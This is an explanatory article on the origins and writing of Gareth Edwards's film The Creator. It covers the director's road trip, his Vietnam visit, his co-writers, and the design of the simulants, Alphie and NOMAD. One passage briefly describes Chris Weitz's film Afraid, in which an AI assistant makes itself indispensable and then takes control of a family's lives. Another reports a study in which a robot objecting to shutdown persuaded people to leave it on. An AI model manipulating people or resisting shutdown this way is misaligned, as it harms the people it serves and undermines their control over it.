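# How Gareth Edwards Conceived The Creator

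## The film, its director and the road trip that started the story

*The Creator* is an American science fiction film about a war between the United States and artificial intelligence (AI). The British director Gareth Edwards devised the story and wrote the screenplay with Chris Weitz, who had co-written Edwards's previous film. 20th Century Studios released it in North America on 29 September 2023. The film cost about $80 million, earned $104.3 million worldwide and received Academy Award nominations for visual effects and sound.

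Edwards comes from Nuneaton, in the English Midlands, and spent years making visual effects before directing his first feature, *Monsters* (2010), in which a journalist escorts an American tourist through a part of Mexico overrun by aliens. He shot it in Central America with a tiny crew and made all 250 effects shots in his bedroom. He then directed two Hollywood films, *Godzilla* (2014) and *Rogue One: A Star Wars Story* (2016).

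*The Creator* takes place in an alternate history in which robotics advanced rapidly in the 1950s. In 2055 a nuclear warhead explodes over Los Angeles, the US government blames AI, and Western countries ban it. AI remains legal in New Asia, a region covering East, South and Southeast Asia. People there live alongside simulants, robots with human faces and visible machinery at the back of the head. The US military bombs the simulants' settlements from an orbiting station, NOMAD (North American Orbital Mobile Aerospace Defense), and hunts for Nirmata, the unknown designer of New Asia's advanced AI.

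Joshua Taylor (John David Washington), an American soldier, is living undercover in New Asia with his pregnant wife Maya (Gemma Chan) when a raid exposes him and a NOMAD strike apparently kills her. Five years later the army shows him evidence that she survived and sends him back to find a new weapon, Alpha-O. The weapon is a simulant child who can control technology remotely. Joshua names her Alphie (Madeleine Yuna Voyles), disobeys his orders and takes her with him to look for Maya. He learns that Maya is Nirmata and that she modelled Alphie on their unborn child. A simulant soldier tells him that human error caused the Los Angeles explosion. Joshua finds Maya in a coma and takes her off life support. He and Alphie then board NOMAD and destroy it. Alphie escapes to Earth, where the simulants greet her as a new Nirmata. Joshua dies as NOMAD explodes, embracing a simulant who carries Maya's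 memories.

### A robot film without a story

Edwards settled on robots before he had a plot, a setting or a character. "The Holy Trinity of science fiction is spaceships, alien monsters, robots," he said in Lucasfilm's *How Gareth Edwards and ILM's Jay Cooper Went DIY for The Creator*. He had already made one spaceship film and two monster films, so he was going to make a robot film "no matter what". He gave Ryder the same explanation in *Director Gareth Edwards Talks Bold Sci-Fi Blockbuster The Creator*, and added that after *Rogue One* he thought about robots all the time.

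Edwards came to AI more or less by elimination. He was asked in BFI's *Gareth Edwards on his futuristic AI war film The Creator* what had interested him about the subject, and he said he had wanted to do a robot movie and threw the AI in because he liked the idea. He said he ran into the problems of AI once he tried to do the idea justice and to imagine how the robots might feel.

He cared as much about how he would make his next film as about what it would be. After *Rogue One*, he needed to "get off the merry-go-round" of Hollywood, as he put it in GamesRadar+'s *The Creator director Gareth Edwards explains why he had a multi-year break*. He had been shocked to have all the money he could want on a big production and still find himself limited, and he daydreamed about sending a bag of that cash back in time to himself on *Monsters*. His concern with how he worked may help explain why an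 idea that called for real landscapes in Asia later appealed to him so strongly.

### The drive to Iowa

After *Rogue One*, Edwards drove from Los Angeles to Iowa with his girlfriend to visit her parents. He has told the story of that drive many times, most fully in the BFI interview. The order of events matters because one glance out of a window gave him only part of the idea.

He was not trying to think of a film. In a statement for the studio, reprinted in The Writing Studio's *Writer-director Gareth Edwards talks about what it takes to be a Filmmaker*, he compared the end of a production to formatting a hard drive, because two years of ideas and images vanish and leave the mind blank. He put on some music, probably by Hans Zimmer (who later composed the film's score), and watched the farmland go by. Then he saw a factory in the middle of the tall grass, with what looked like a Japanese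 logo on its side. He wondered what the people inside were making and, being in his own words a science fiction geek, decided it was robots.

The logo is the least certain detail. Edwards usually hedges, saying he "thought" he saw it or that his "memory is" that it was there, and he doesn't name the company or the town in any of these accounts. He took only the guess about robots from the sign, so misreading it would not change the story.

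Next he imagined a robot that had been built in that factory and had never seen anything else, walking out into the field and seeing grass and sky for the first time. He wondered how it would react. "That's a cool little scene in a movie, but not my movie," he remembered thinking. In a Q&A published by Balfour as *Gareth Edwards* (2023), he said he threw the idea away, but it came back.

His hesitation makes sense, because the scene had a feeling in it but gave the robot no reason to leave the building and nobody to meet outside. A moment later, Edwards thought that perhaps "people are coming to kill the robots and one of them escapes". That gave him a chase in which humans attack and a robot runs. He had arrived at roughly the sympathies of the finished film by looking for a reason for the robot to go outside.

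Edwards based the companion on a much older work, *Lone Wolf and Cub*, a Japanese manga series, with a run of films based on it, about a samurai who wanders the country with a small child. He came across one of the films by accident in 2000, late at night on Channel 4, while he was doing effects work at home. The internet was still young, so it took him some time to find out what he had watched and get hold of all the films and books. In an interview, The Playlist's *The Creator*, he said he loved the pairing of "a sort of jaded warrior and a little child". He had tried to use it in *Monsters*, but the people he was making that film with told him that soldiers would cost too much, so he wrote a love story instead. "I only have five ideas," he joked, so he has to be careful when he uses them.

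On the road to Iowa, he combined this pairing with the factory and made the escaped robot a little kid. By the time the couple reached her parents' house, he had the film in his head. That normally takes him months, so he saw the speed as a sign that this should be his next project.

The speed is less surprising if half of the idea was sixteen years old. Den of Geek's magazine feature *The Creator* describes the warrior and child as a concept that Edwards had been "batting around" before the drive. He may also have finished less of the story in the car than he usually implies. In Treese's *The Creator Interview*, he said that after *Star Wars* he toyed with different versions of a robot film, and that "for the longest time, the polarity was a bit different". Then he made the child the robot and the project "suddenly became quite achievable". Presumably the earlier version had a robot guarding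 a human child. "The longest time" would be an odd way to describe a few days of driving, though the change could have happened then. At the film's press conference he claimed only that he had "the basics of the whole movie" on arrival, according to The Hollywood News' *Everything we learned from Gareth Edwards during 'The Creator' Press Conference*. He also said that he tried many ways of dividing the world before he chose America against New Asia. The evidence seems to support, at most, that he ended the drive with an outline that included the escape and the pair of travellers.

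Edwards never identifies the field scene in the finished film, in which Joshua first finds Alphie in a guarded compound in New Asia. The nearest image comes at the end, when Joshua and the simulant Maya run to each other through the crops that grow aboard NOMAD. But Edwards told Bui, in *What Happens After The Creator's Ending is "Up for Grabs," Director Says*, that this part of the station represented heaven, and he did not connect it with Iowa. The film keeps more of the original situation than of the image, since armed humans still break into a building to destroy what is inside, and a robot still gets out.

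### The monk in the temple

A logo was the only part of the Iowa outline that required Asia. Edwards found his setting on a visit to Vietnam. He hates writing and can only do it by shutting himself in a hotel, so he was staying at a resort in Thailand to write when Jordan Vogt-Roberts, the director of *Kong: Skull Island* (2017), texted him from Vietnam and invited him over. Edwards planned to stay for a day but spent a week travelling up and down the country, he said in IGN's *Gareth Edwards Never Meant to Make Franchise Films Like Rogue One*.

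The invitation was partly business, which Edwards tends to leave out. Vietnam had made Vogt-Roberts its tourism ambassador that March, and DTiNews' *King Kong and Godzilla directors visit Ha Long Bay* (2017) described the outing with Edwards as one of his first efforts in the job. In Vietcetera's *Vivid Sci-Fi Meets Vietnamese Scapes* (2023), Edwards recalled that during a boat trip a woman who "must have been 90 years old" pointed at Vogt-Roberts and shouted "King Kong!"

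When he travels, Edwards plays what he calls a "silly little game" of picturing the people around him as robots. In Vietnam he pictured a Buddhist monk walking through a temple as a robot, and could not stop thinking about one question: "why would a robot be a monk?" He described the moment to Watson (2023), in *Gareth Edwards' new sci-fi epic The Creator*, and said he was excited by the spirituality with a science fiction robot on top of it. He told Ryder that he wondered what religion a robot could possibly follow.

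The factory robot in the Iowa field is alone and has never seen the sky, but a robot monk has a temple, other monks to live with and, presumably, beliefs about what happens when it stops working. To explain the monk, Edwards needed a society where machines had been around long enough to adopt its customs, as they have in New Asia.

Vietnam also reminded Edwards of war films. He had never been there before and knew the country from *Apocalypse Now* (1979) and *Platoon* (1986), so when he looked at the landscape he remembered those films and imagined robots in them. He also thought about James Cameron, who had taken the Vietnam War into space with *Aliens* (1986) and, to a degree, *Avatar* (2009). Edwards wanted to do the opposite and bring science fiction to the paddy fields. He could not think of a film that had done this. He told BFI that a science fiction director is always looking for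 "the little gap on the Blu-ray shelf", and he thought he had found one. He imagined huge futuristic structures rising out of the fields, and described the idea as *Apocalypse Now* in the world of *Blade Runner*. It also made him anxious, because he was sure that somebody would make this film one day and that he would be jealous of them, so he felt he was in a race to make it first.

Edwards's influences went back further than the road trip. According to Vietcetera, he had pitched the look of *Rogue One* to Lucasfilm with material from the Vietnam War, so he had already combined that war with spaceships. At about the age of twelve, he had also seen Hong Kong and Thailand on a family holiday, which "blew my mind", as he said at the press conference. The robot monk joins the distant past to the far future with nothing in between, which Edwards admired George Lucas for doing. He thought cities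 like Bangkok had both on the same street, with a *Blade Runner* skyline and, around a corner, a temple with a monk in it.

### Which came first

Edwards has given two incompatible accounts of the order of these events. In the studio statement and the BFI interview, the factory came first. He had the story by the time he reached Iowa, then went to Thailand to write it, and the trip to Vietnam interrupted the writing. Edwards repeats the last two points in the IGN interview, where he says he saw Vietnam through a science fiction lens "because I had this movie in my head".

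Edwards gave a different account to the trade magazine Post. In that version, he was in Thailand "writing another sci-fi film" and had finished it when the text from Vogt-Roberts arrived. He toured Vietnam, pictured the monks as robots and came away with what he called the "world" of a new film. He drove past the factory only after that trip, and it sparked "the whole story idea". In both accounts the story came from the Midwest and the world from Vietnam, but they differ on the order of events and on what he was writing in Thailand.

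Several smaller differences between his accounts are harmless. Edwards has called the drive both three and four days long. He told Den of Geek that it took place over Thanksgiving, while he was promoting *Rogue One*, but elsewhere he said he had just finished that film. Both could be true, since Thanksgiving 2016 fell about three weeks before *Rogue One* opened. Four days is a long drive for a holiday in the middle of a press tour, though, so the detail is slightly doubtful. A second Den of Geek article, *The Creator Wants Us to Consider a Happier Future With AI*, puts the first spark nearly seven years before the film's release, which also points to late 2016. The versions he gave Watson and Ryder start in Vietnam and leave out the factory, but in both he already wants to make a robot film, so they don't contradict the factory story.

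The cinematographer Greig Fraser's account gives an earlier date. According to Holben, in *The Creator*, Fraser and Edwards began discussing the project while they were still working on *Rogue One*. However, Fraser recalls Edwards's plan to shoot it the way he shot *Monsters*, so they may have discussed only a method and a vague wish for robots, without the factory or the child.

The order can be checked because the Vietnamese press covered the trip. An (2017), in *'Godzilla' director visits 'Kong' filming locations in Vietnam*, reported that Vogt-Roberts took Edwards to Trang An, in Ninh Binh province, and then on Tuesday 6 June 2017 to Ha Long Bay, which they saw from a seaplane. If the drive to Iowa happened at Thanksgiving 2016, the factory came first by a little over six months and the sequence in Post is wrong. For that sequence to be right, the drive must have happened in the second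 half of 2017 or later, long after the promotion of *Rogue One* had ended.

The factory probably did come first, but the evidence is thinner than the number of interviews makes it look. Edwards's memory is the only source for the date of the drive, and most of the tellings come from a single publicity campaign in 2023, for which the studio had issued the factory-first version under his name. He was fairly open about having picked one story among several. In press conference remarks quoted by Nerd Reactor, he said there are "lots of ways of trying to explain where the idea came from" and introduced the factory as "the most unique one", which he remembered very clearly.

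The Post's version of what Edwards was writing in Thailand is better supported. He told Balfour that he started writing *The Creator* in, he guessed, 2018, and he told Den of Geek that the first draft dated from about four years before the release, which would be 2019. Both dates suggest that he was writing something else in June 2017, when he had forbidden himself to leave his hotel until he finished the script. He also told IGN that he was supposed to be doing another project when he took *The Creator* to a production company, though he did not say what it was.

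Most of what Edwards has said could be true if he thought of the robot child on the road in late 2016, went to Thailand the next year to write a different film, and toured Vietnam with the robot story still in mind. He may then have confused the later retreats where he wrote *The Creator* with the one that Vogt-Roberts interrupted. This is a guess, and it would be easier to check if he had told Post the name of the other script.

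## Writing the screenplay with Chris Weitz

Edwards still had to write down whatever he had worked out by the time he reached Iowa, and he regards screenwriting as "the worst homework in the world". He told BFI that he thinks of his writing retreats as a punishment, so he picks a nice place to be stuck in. In most of his accounts, he wrote the first draft of *The Creator* on a retreat in Thailand.

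Shutting himself away got Edwards to type, but the story still had gaps, so he talked it through with Kiri Hart, a producer on *Rogue One* and the first person he met on his way into *Star Wars*. He called her a "story therapist" in an interview with the website io9, which Gizmodo Australia also ran. He said that a story can be painful to get out of your head and "you don't know all the answers", but that Hart would pull at a string until the film came out. He thinks he would probably never have written it if she hadn't made him say it all out loud. He doesn't say when they had these conversations, but if he needed them to write at all, they presumably came before or during the first draft.

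Hart became one of the film's producers. When Collider asked Edwards in early 2024 to name an unsung hero of the production, he mentioned her second, saying she "helped develop it".

### Edwards, Amini, Weitz

Edwards also told io9 that he wrote a draft himself, and that Hossein Amini, a screenwriter who also worked on the *Star Wars* series *Obi-Wan Kenobi*, then wrote another. Amini did what Edwards called "amazing work" and left for other projects. Weitz took over and wrote "more drafts". "Essentially they made me look good," Edwards said.

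According to The Writing Studio, Edwards has sole credit for the story and shares the screenplay credit with Weitz. Amini has no writing credit, and Hart is credited as a producer. Hollywood writing credits generally depend on how much of a writer's work survives in the final script, so a writer can go uncredited without being treated unfairly if later writers replace most of their draft. Edwards does not say what Amini changed or how much of it Weitz kept.

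Early publicity left out Weitz. A casting report by the trade site Deadline, reposted by Hart's law firm, Cohen Gardner, named Edwards as the only writer. According to GamesRadar+, Edwards and Weitz started work in 2020, so Weitz was probably on the film before the Deadline report.

Edwards mostly praises Weitz's temperament. He told io9 that Weitz is "crazy smart", with a very dark sense of humour and a spiritual side, and that a profound conversation with him can turn into a dark joke in an instant. Edwards likes to talk that way too. His one concrete example is from *Rogue One*, for which Weitz came up with the line a blind warrior repeats as a prayer, "I'm one with the Force and the Force is with me". Edwards thought Weitz's "quite Buddhist outlook" was right for *The Creator*.

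The Buddhism in *The Creator* was probably there before Weitz joined. Edwards had already pictured a robot monk in a Vietnamese temple, and by his own account two writers had produced drafts before Weitz arrived. Weitz may have given the simulants more beliefs, or better ways of talking about them, but Edwards does not credit him with any specific scene, character or line in the film.

Edwards comes closest to describing how he and Weitz worked in a remark about casting. In Above the Line's *The Creator Director Gareth Edwards on Creating an Original Sci-Fi Movie*, he said that he and "the writer", who could be Weitz or Amini, were both men and wrote the characters as men, knowing that they would later choose the most interesting actors and make some of the characters women. He took the idea from *Alien* (1979), whose makers, he said, wrote Ripley for a man. This is how Allison Janney, who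 he thought normally plays mothers, came to play Colonel Howell, the officer hunting Joshua and Alphie.

### A co-writer on strike

Weitz could settle much of this, and he had a good opportunity in 2024 while promoting *Afraid*, a horror film he wrote and directed about an AI assistant that makes itself indispensable to a family and then takes control of their lives. In Monster Fest's *Filmmaker Chris Weitz Talks AFRAID* (2024), the interviewer mentioned *The Creator* and asked about moving from science fiction to horror. Weitz talked about jump scares and the tutorials he had from the production company, Blumhouse. In the Motion Picture Association's *How “Afraid” Writer/Director Chris Weitz Cracked the Artificial Intelligence Code*, he looked back over his career and discussed *American Pie*, *The Golden Compass* and *Rogue One*, but did not mention *The Creator*. He did not mention it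 in his interview with Supanova either.

Weitz told Monster Fest that *Afraid* was the first thing he had ever done "from scratch", which may indirectly support Edwards's account that Weitz joined an existing story.

The AI in *Afraid* is also close to the opposite of Alphie. Weitz imagined a chatbot let loose on the entire internet and decided that it would go insane and despise people. He told Monster Fest that he began writing the film about three years earlier, around 2021, before *The Creator* went into production. But he also traces the idea to a *New York Times* journalist's conversation with Microsoft's chatbot Sydney in February 2023, so his dates may be no more reliable than Edwards's. Weitz could have invented a kind robot and a cruel one in the same year, but nothing in these interviews suggests that the sympathy for AI in *The Creator* came from him.

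Weitz could hardly have talked about the film in 2023. The Writers Guild of America was on strike from May until the week *The Creator* opened, and its rules stopped members from promoting films for the studios. The actors were also on strike. Edwards, who did the publicity without his cast, compared himself to "a groom in an empty church" in the Los Angeles Times' *An AI nukes Hollywood in ‘The Creator.’* (2023). Disney, which owns 20th Century Studios, could have avoided the strikes by moving the release. Edwards told Above the Line that he and his colleagues asked about this in the summer, and that the executives showed the season's competing films on a wall of screens. All of them were sequels, franchise films or adaptations, so they kept the date.

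The writers' strike also put Edwards in an odd position, since he had both written and directed the film. Buss notes in *‘The Creator’ director Gareth Edwards on AI, Hollywood, and ‘Rogue One’ drama* that he appeared on the Los Angeles radio station KCRW "as a director, not writer". He could not fully separate the two roles, and in the same interview he described the original script and the studio's response to it. Without the strike, Weitz might have joined him to discuss his own drafts. Most of what Edwards has said about Weitz's and Amini's work comes from one answer to io9.

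### Working backwards from heaven

Edwards has said much more about the script's ending than about who wrote which part. He told Bui that he had planned to finish with Joshua "being reunited with his wife in heaven", and that "everything worked backwards" from there.

He explained the idea further to Collider. Alphie is trying to understand death. She asks Joshua about heaven, he tells her that it is a place in the sky, and she looks up at NOMAD and thinks that must be it. When they find Maya in a coma, Alphie believes that switching Maya off will send her there. On the station, Alphie finds a simulant with Maya's face and takes this as proof that she was right. When Joshua runs to Maya, he symbolically joins his wife in heaven.

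Much of the plot can be worked out backwards from this scene, which requires Maya to die, Joshua to get into the sky, and some way of bringing her back. Edwards used brain scanning to bring her back. He said in TheWrap's *‘The Creator’ Director Gareth Edwards Answers All Your Burning Questions* that an artificial brain seemed a very long way off when he was writing, so he supposed that people might learn to copy a human brain without understanding how it worked. In the film, this lets the living talk to someone who has just died, but only for ten or twenty seconds. Edwards also wanted a resurrection because stories about messiahs tend to have one.

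Edwards also protected the reunion in the edit. He and his editors had to cut the first assembly from about five hours to roughly two. They removed a five-minute sequence in which Joshua floats outside NOMAD and tries to get back to the shuttle. Washington had suffered a good deal on wires to film it, but the story made sense without it. Edwards told Collider that the reunion was the reason for everything else in the film and "can never ever change". Bui describes the filmed version as not quite the original plan, presumably because Joshua ends up in a greenhouse in orbit rather than an actual afterlife.

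The ending is also much like that of Edwards's previous film, *Rogue One*, in which the heroes die in each other's arms while the planet around them is destroyed. "I guess I'm just a fan of everybody dying," he said when TheWrap raised the comparison. The producer Jim Spencer, who has known him for twenty years, told The Mary Sue that Edwards is very good at upsetting people, especially at the end of a film.

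All this is hard to reconcile with the factory story. In the version Edwards told BFI, the story developed forwards from the robot in the field and included no wife or heaven. He gave Above the Line yet another starting point. Asked about Nirmata, he described someone who is public enemy number one to one side and a saviour to the other, and said, "That was the beginning of it." He seems to trace the film's beginning to whatever the interviewer has just asked about.

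The accounts are compatible if they describe different stages of the work. From the factory, Edwards had a child on the run and a warrior to protect her, but no reason for the warrior to be in New Asia and no destination for the pair. A wife who may still be alive gives the warrior a reason to be there, and their reunion ends the journey. Once Edwards had an opening situation and a last scene, working back from the last scene would be a sensible way to join them. It would also suit his general method. He told /Film's *The Creator Director Gareth Edwards On Finding The Heart* that he sees a story as a circle, with the hero facing the opposite way by the halfway point, and Joshua begins and ends the film with Maya. On this reading, Edwards planned the ending after the drive but before he wrote the script. The working title, *True Love*, offers some support, since it fits a story about a husband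 and wife better than one about a robot that has never seen the sky.

### The end of True Love

Edwards wrote and shot the film under the title *True Love*. He told Collider that the title lasted until close to the summer of 2023, when he went to a big marketing meeting. Disney's research had found that people took the film for a romantic comedy, even when they saw the title on the poster, and the audience it needed seemed unlikely to come. The studio tested a range of other names, and *The Creator* got the best response. Edwards felt he could live with it, but he kept stumbling over the new name in interviews. The cinematographer Oren Soffer, who already had a "True Love" tattoo, was pleased about the change because nobody else in the world would have one.

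Edwards told Above the Line that the old title, *True Love*, makes total sense once you have seen the film, but that doesn't help someone looking at a poster. The new title shifts the emphasis to Nirmata and away from Joshua's marriage, and it can mislead too. An interviewer for Cinamore thought the film's chapter headings referred to the creator of the title. Edwards explained that they dated from *True Love* and stood for the people Joshua loved.

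### The test reel

The studio had approved the film long before this, but it had needed more than a script to persuade it. Edwards wanted to shoot in real places with a small crew and design the science fiction afterwards, which would cost far less than building sets, but the studio doubted that this would work. So, as he recalled in his statement for the studio, he and Spencer secretly took a camera on what they called a location scout and shot a short film. Industrial Light & Magic (ILM), the effects company that George Lucas founded for *Star Wars*, then added robots, vehicles and buildings to about 50 shots. Seastrom (2024), in *The Creator: Gareth Edwards, ILM, and the Art of Collaboration*, reports that artists painted over individual frames and projected the results back into the footage, which let them finish shots in three or four days that usually take two or three months. A handful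 of these shots are in the finished film. "The studio was blown away," Edwards wrote, and it approved the film, although he told Collider that ILM also had to commit to effects that nobody had designed yet. The short film did more to settle doubts about method and cost than any doubts about the story, and Edwards spent all of pre-production working on the studio's notes about why anyone would ban AI.

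## How the simulants, Alphie and NOMAD were built into the premise

The studio wanted a better reason for humans to fear the robots, but Edwards found it much easier to explain why the robots might resent humans. He told the Los Angeles Times that the "obvious starting point" was AI as the bad guy, but that this "flips very easily" once you consider AI's side. Humans are trying to enslave it and give it no rights, he said, so "we're clearly the baddie".

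It isn't clear that Edwards ever planned a film with an AI villain. In the factory story, he imagines humans coming to kill the robots moments after his first idea, and he doesn't describe a draft with the sides reversed. He may have meant only that robot films usually start with an AI villain.

Edwards called the AI in his script a "fairy-tale device", a metaphor for people who are different, or "the other". He told the Los Angeles Times that you could take any nationality or ethnicity, and that he "just labeled them AI" and showed their point of view. In del Barco's NPR report, *He wrote this film before AI was a hot topic*, he said that we always reject and fear people who are different, "and vice versa, they do the same to us".

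Edwards wanted each side to fear the other. He told BFI that the most interesting drama is like two trains heading for each other. From inside either train there is no reason to stop, and both are "totally right". If there is just a goodie and a baddie, he said, the film is over once you kill the baddie. In Looper's *The Creator's Gareth Edwards Debates AI, Evil And The Robo-Apocalypse*, he said that an actor who thinks he is playing a bad guy will do a terrible job, because nobody thinks of himself that way.

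Colonel Howell makes the best case for the American side. She lost both her sons in the war, and insurgents tortured one of them after a simulant seduced and tricked him. Joshua also has reason to hate AI, because he lost his parents and brother in the Los Angeles explosion. Washington gave him a more complicated history in Total Film's *Gareth Edwards and John David Washington talk new sci-fi epic The Creator* (2023). In his version, Joshua's mother used AI to get closer to God, and his father used simulants to help get kids off the streets. Washington's Joshua also has family roots in Papua New Guinea and grew up feeling not quite American enough, or Black enough, so he was already one of "the other" before he met Alphie.

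### Humans in their heads

The metaphor works only if the audience sees the simulants as people. Edwards told Watson that robots in films tend to be "a little bit cold", and that he wanted his to "100% feel they're human". He filmed in real villages and temples with local people as extras. He did not tell them who would become a robot, because he thought they would behave differently if they knew. According to Lucasfilm, he told everyone they might end up as a robot but "you're a human in your head", and asked them to imagine a contemporary war film.

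Edwards often didn't know during filming which actors would become simulants. In Seastrom's account for ILM, a member of the effects team recalls him saying "Don't know" about this. The team member therefore noted where Edwards pointed the camera and what was behind the actors, because the artists would need those backgrounds if they later digitally cut holes in an actor's head.

After filming, Edwards chose which people in the footage would become robots. He told Total Film that the more natural people were, the more exciting it was to turn them into AI, although Lucasfilm describes his choices as almost random. One robot panics at a live grenade, another lounges in a chair, and a third unwraps a candy bar for a child. Jay Cooper, ILM's visual effects supervisor, was fairly sure no other film had tried the candy bar shot.

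The simulants' heads took longer. Edwards described the process to Goldman in Fandom's *Gareth Edwards on His Approach to Artificial Life and Future Tech* (2023). James Clyne, the production designer, built a digital robot with a metal skull and throat, laid the actor over it and deleted skin in different places to see what showed through. They tried about 50 combinations. The shape of a head limited them more than they expected. For example, the ear makes people expect any hole near it to be round. When they removed the throat and kept only a face, the result looked like "a decapitated person". They put back enough skin to run down inside the collar, and Edwards thought, "I like that person now."

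Edwards was describing his own reaction here and didn't mention testing the heads on an audience. Cooper told Animation Magazine that the aim was to do enough to be worthwhile, but not so much that viewers could not bond with the character.

Later research suggests his instinct was sound. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025) showed people videos of humans abusing various robots and found that empathy rose as the robots became more human-like. Some viewers felt sorry for a six-legged "spider" robot but called their reaction illogical. They didn't say this about a more human-like robot, and one viewer pictured a small child being bullied.

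A human shape can also provoke people. To promote the film, the studio seated simulants in the crowd at an American football game, and responses ranged from amusement to terror. Edwards told Watson it was "a very aggressive reaction", which made him wonder whether people would treat real humanoid AI the same way. However, the fans were reacting to a publicity stunt and, unlike the film's audience, had not spent two hours with the simulants.

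### A weapon aged six

Edwards likes to annoy his friends and family with dilemmas that have no easy way out. One example he gave Total Film was whether you would go back in time and kill Hitler when he was still an innocent four-year-old. Alphie comes from the same habit. Edwards told Above the Line that to win the war and save humanity, all Joshua has to do is "kill a six-year-old kid". He thought he would like to watch a film like that and see where it went.

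Joshua has a harder problem than the time traveller, who knows what the child will do. Joshua has only his commanders' word that humanity will go extinct unless he kills Alphie, and they have already hidden from him their belief that Maya is Nirmata. He also doesn't know whether Alphie is conscious. Edwards told Watson that Joshua starts to wonder whether switching her off would be murder or "just like closing a laptop". He described the risk of sparing her to Total Film: "Are you jeopardising the future of humanity because of a trick?"

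Edwards says there is no easy answer, but he and Clyne gave the audience a lot of help. In The Credits' *Production Designer James Clyne Fabricates the Future*, Clyne explained that they left Alphie's face alone so that Voyles could act, and took off the back of her head as if removing the back of a VCR. Several rings inside the hole spin at different speeds depending on what she is feeling, a design that assumes she has feelings. Clyne compared the rings to a thought bubble in a cartoon.

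Alphie is less sure about her status. When Joshua tells her only good people go to heaven, she concludes neither of them can go, because "you're not good, and I'm not a person".

The trailer reminded some viewers of *Terminator 2* (1991), another film with a child under threat in a war against machines. Edwards instead pointed Total Film to *The Hit* (1984), in which two criminals drive an informer across Spain towards Paris, where he is to be killed, and the three bond on the way. Joshua likewise travels with someone he expects to have to kill. Edwards took the pairing of a warrior and a child from *Lone Wolf and Cub*, but that warrior protects the child from the start.

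Each side also sees Alphie's maker, Nirmata, differently. Edwards told Above the Line that Nirmata is "the Oppenheimer of AI" and that the West hunts him as it hunted Osama bin Laden. Edwards referred to Nirmata as "he", presumably to avoid revealing that Nirmata is Maya. In an interview quoted by Inverse, he said that to AI and the people of Asia, Nirmata is "like God, creating all these beautiful people".

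The religious side of the premise has literal consequences in the plot. Simulants cannot harm Maya, who is Nirmata, so they keep her on life support for years. She cannot die until Joshua, her human husband, switches her off, which is roughly what the army wanted him to do to Alphie. Alphie's full code name, Alpha Omega, echoes a title of God in the Book of Revelation, which suits her role as a new Nirmata.

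### The robot dinosaurs

According to del Barco, Edwards said real experiments on empathy had inspired him. Her example was an exercise by Kate Darling, an MIT Media Lab researcher who studies how people relate to robots. Edwards doesn't name Darling in the remarks del Barco broadcast, so del Barco may have chosen the example herself.

Darling ran the exercise with a friend, Hannes Gassert, at the Lift conference in Geneva. They used five Pleos, toy dinosaurs about the size of a small dog that cry when held upside down. Five teams named their dinosaurs, played with them for about an hour and put on a fashion show. Then Darling and Gassert brought out a hammer, a hatchet and other tools and told everyone to torture and kill the robots.

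Nobody would even hit one of the robot dinosaurs. The organisers offered to spare a team's dinosaur if the team destroyed somebody else's, but that didn't work either. Darling recalled in Hidden Brain's *Could You Kill A Robot* that one woman stood over a dinosaur trying to do it and ended up petting it. Finally the organisers threatened to destroy all five unless someone took the hatchet to one. A man stood up and brought it down on a robot's neck while the people in the room winced, and a half-joking silence followed.

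This is close to Joshua's situation, including the final bargain of one robot's life for everyone else's. But it is weak evidence about people in general, because the participants had an audience and, as Darling acknowledges in *Why we have an emotional connection to robots*, it "wasn't a controlled study". She followed it with a small laboratory study at MIT in which people had to smash HEXBUGs, simple toys that scuttle like insects. Those with more empathy for other people hesitated longer. Darling does not think robots can feel anything, but she is interested in what cruelty to them might do to us.

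In an experiment reported in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) had 85 people spend about ten minutes with a robot and then choose whether to switch it off. People were more likely to leave it on if it objected to being switched off.

But the same paper describes an earlier robot version of Stanley Milgram's obedience studies, in which every participant followed orders and gave the robot the maximum electric shock, compared with 40% in the matching experiment with a human victim. Joshua is a soldier under orders, so he is more like those participants than the people in Geneva who had just dressed up robot dinosaurs. His refusal is less inevitable than the Geneva story makes it seem, and Edwards needed the long journey to make it believable.

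### The bird and the eye

Edwards told /Film that NOMAD began as a bird of prey and "an all-seeing eye in the sky", and that he and Clyne kept merging the two shapes until the result felt right. The pandemic gave them an extra year and a half for design. Edwards watched Clyne's desktop over Zoom and, by his own account, drove him crazy. He remembers hundreds of rough designs that took about five minutes each, while Clyne told The Credits there were probably 1,000. They settled on the shape after Clyne showed him a black bird from an animated sequence in the Pink Floyd film *The Wall* (1982).

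In notes posted with *The Creator - Nomad + Design Sketches*, one of the concept artists put NOMAD at around 50 miles wide. The artist wanted its weapons area to look like a beak with a bird's eye from below, so the people under it would see both of Edwards's ideas at once.

Edwards connected NOMAD's eye to modern surveillance, telling Goldman that people now live under constant monitoring they cannot see and that NOMAD is "the physical version of that". It can observe everybody, and find and destroy any target. The Americans therefore see it as a protector. Edwards wanted the film to open from their point of view, with NOMAD as "the opposite of the Death Star", the planet-destroying station in *Star Wars*, and as helping to create peace.

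Edwards's first cut contained more scenes of people celebrating NOMAD as a peacekeeping force, but he removed them in the edit. NOMAD also appears in a cartoon that Alphie watches. Animators made it at the last minute because the production had no rights to the real cartoon Voyles was watching on set.

Losing those scenes weakened the case for NOMAD. The finished film shows a great deal of what NOMAD does to villages but little of why an American might be grateful for it. The design probably made this worse. Clyne, who drew it, told The Credits that it has "a menacing, evil presence", which conflicts with the idea of NOMAD as the opposite of the Death Star. He took a similar view of the enormous American tanks, which he gave bright colours because their owners were too confident to bother with camouflage.

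### Where the metaphor strains

Edwards's premise required AI to be both innocent and dangerous. As a metaphor for the other, it had to be innocent, because victims of prejudice have done nothing to earn it. But the two trains and the dilemma over Alphie depended on AI being dangerous, since otherwise the Americans would have no case and Joshua would have nothing to decide.

The conflict is sharpest in Alphie. Edwards told Total Film that every other AI in the story is equal to humans, "basically copy-and-paste", but that she is the singularity, the first AI that will surpass them. She can switch off an army by putting her hands together, which no member of a real persecuted minority can do. Persecutors have often claimed, falsely, that their victims were about to take over. The generals' fear fits that pattern, which could be a defense of Edwards, but by his own account their fear is justified,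 at least about Alphie's abilities.

Edwards took the opposite approach with the Los Angeles bombing. Harun, the simulant soldier played by Ken Watanabe, blames it on a human coding error. When TheWrap asked whether humans had therefore started the war, Edwards compared it to the invasion of Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist. This suits the metaphor well, since a false accusation is a common excuse for persecution. It also removes the Americans' best argument. Earlier in the same interview, Edwards had said that all that mattered to the story about the explosion was "the fact that it was caused by AI", so he may not have decided whether AI was to blame.

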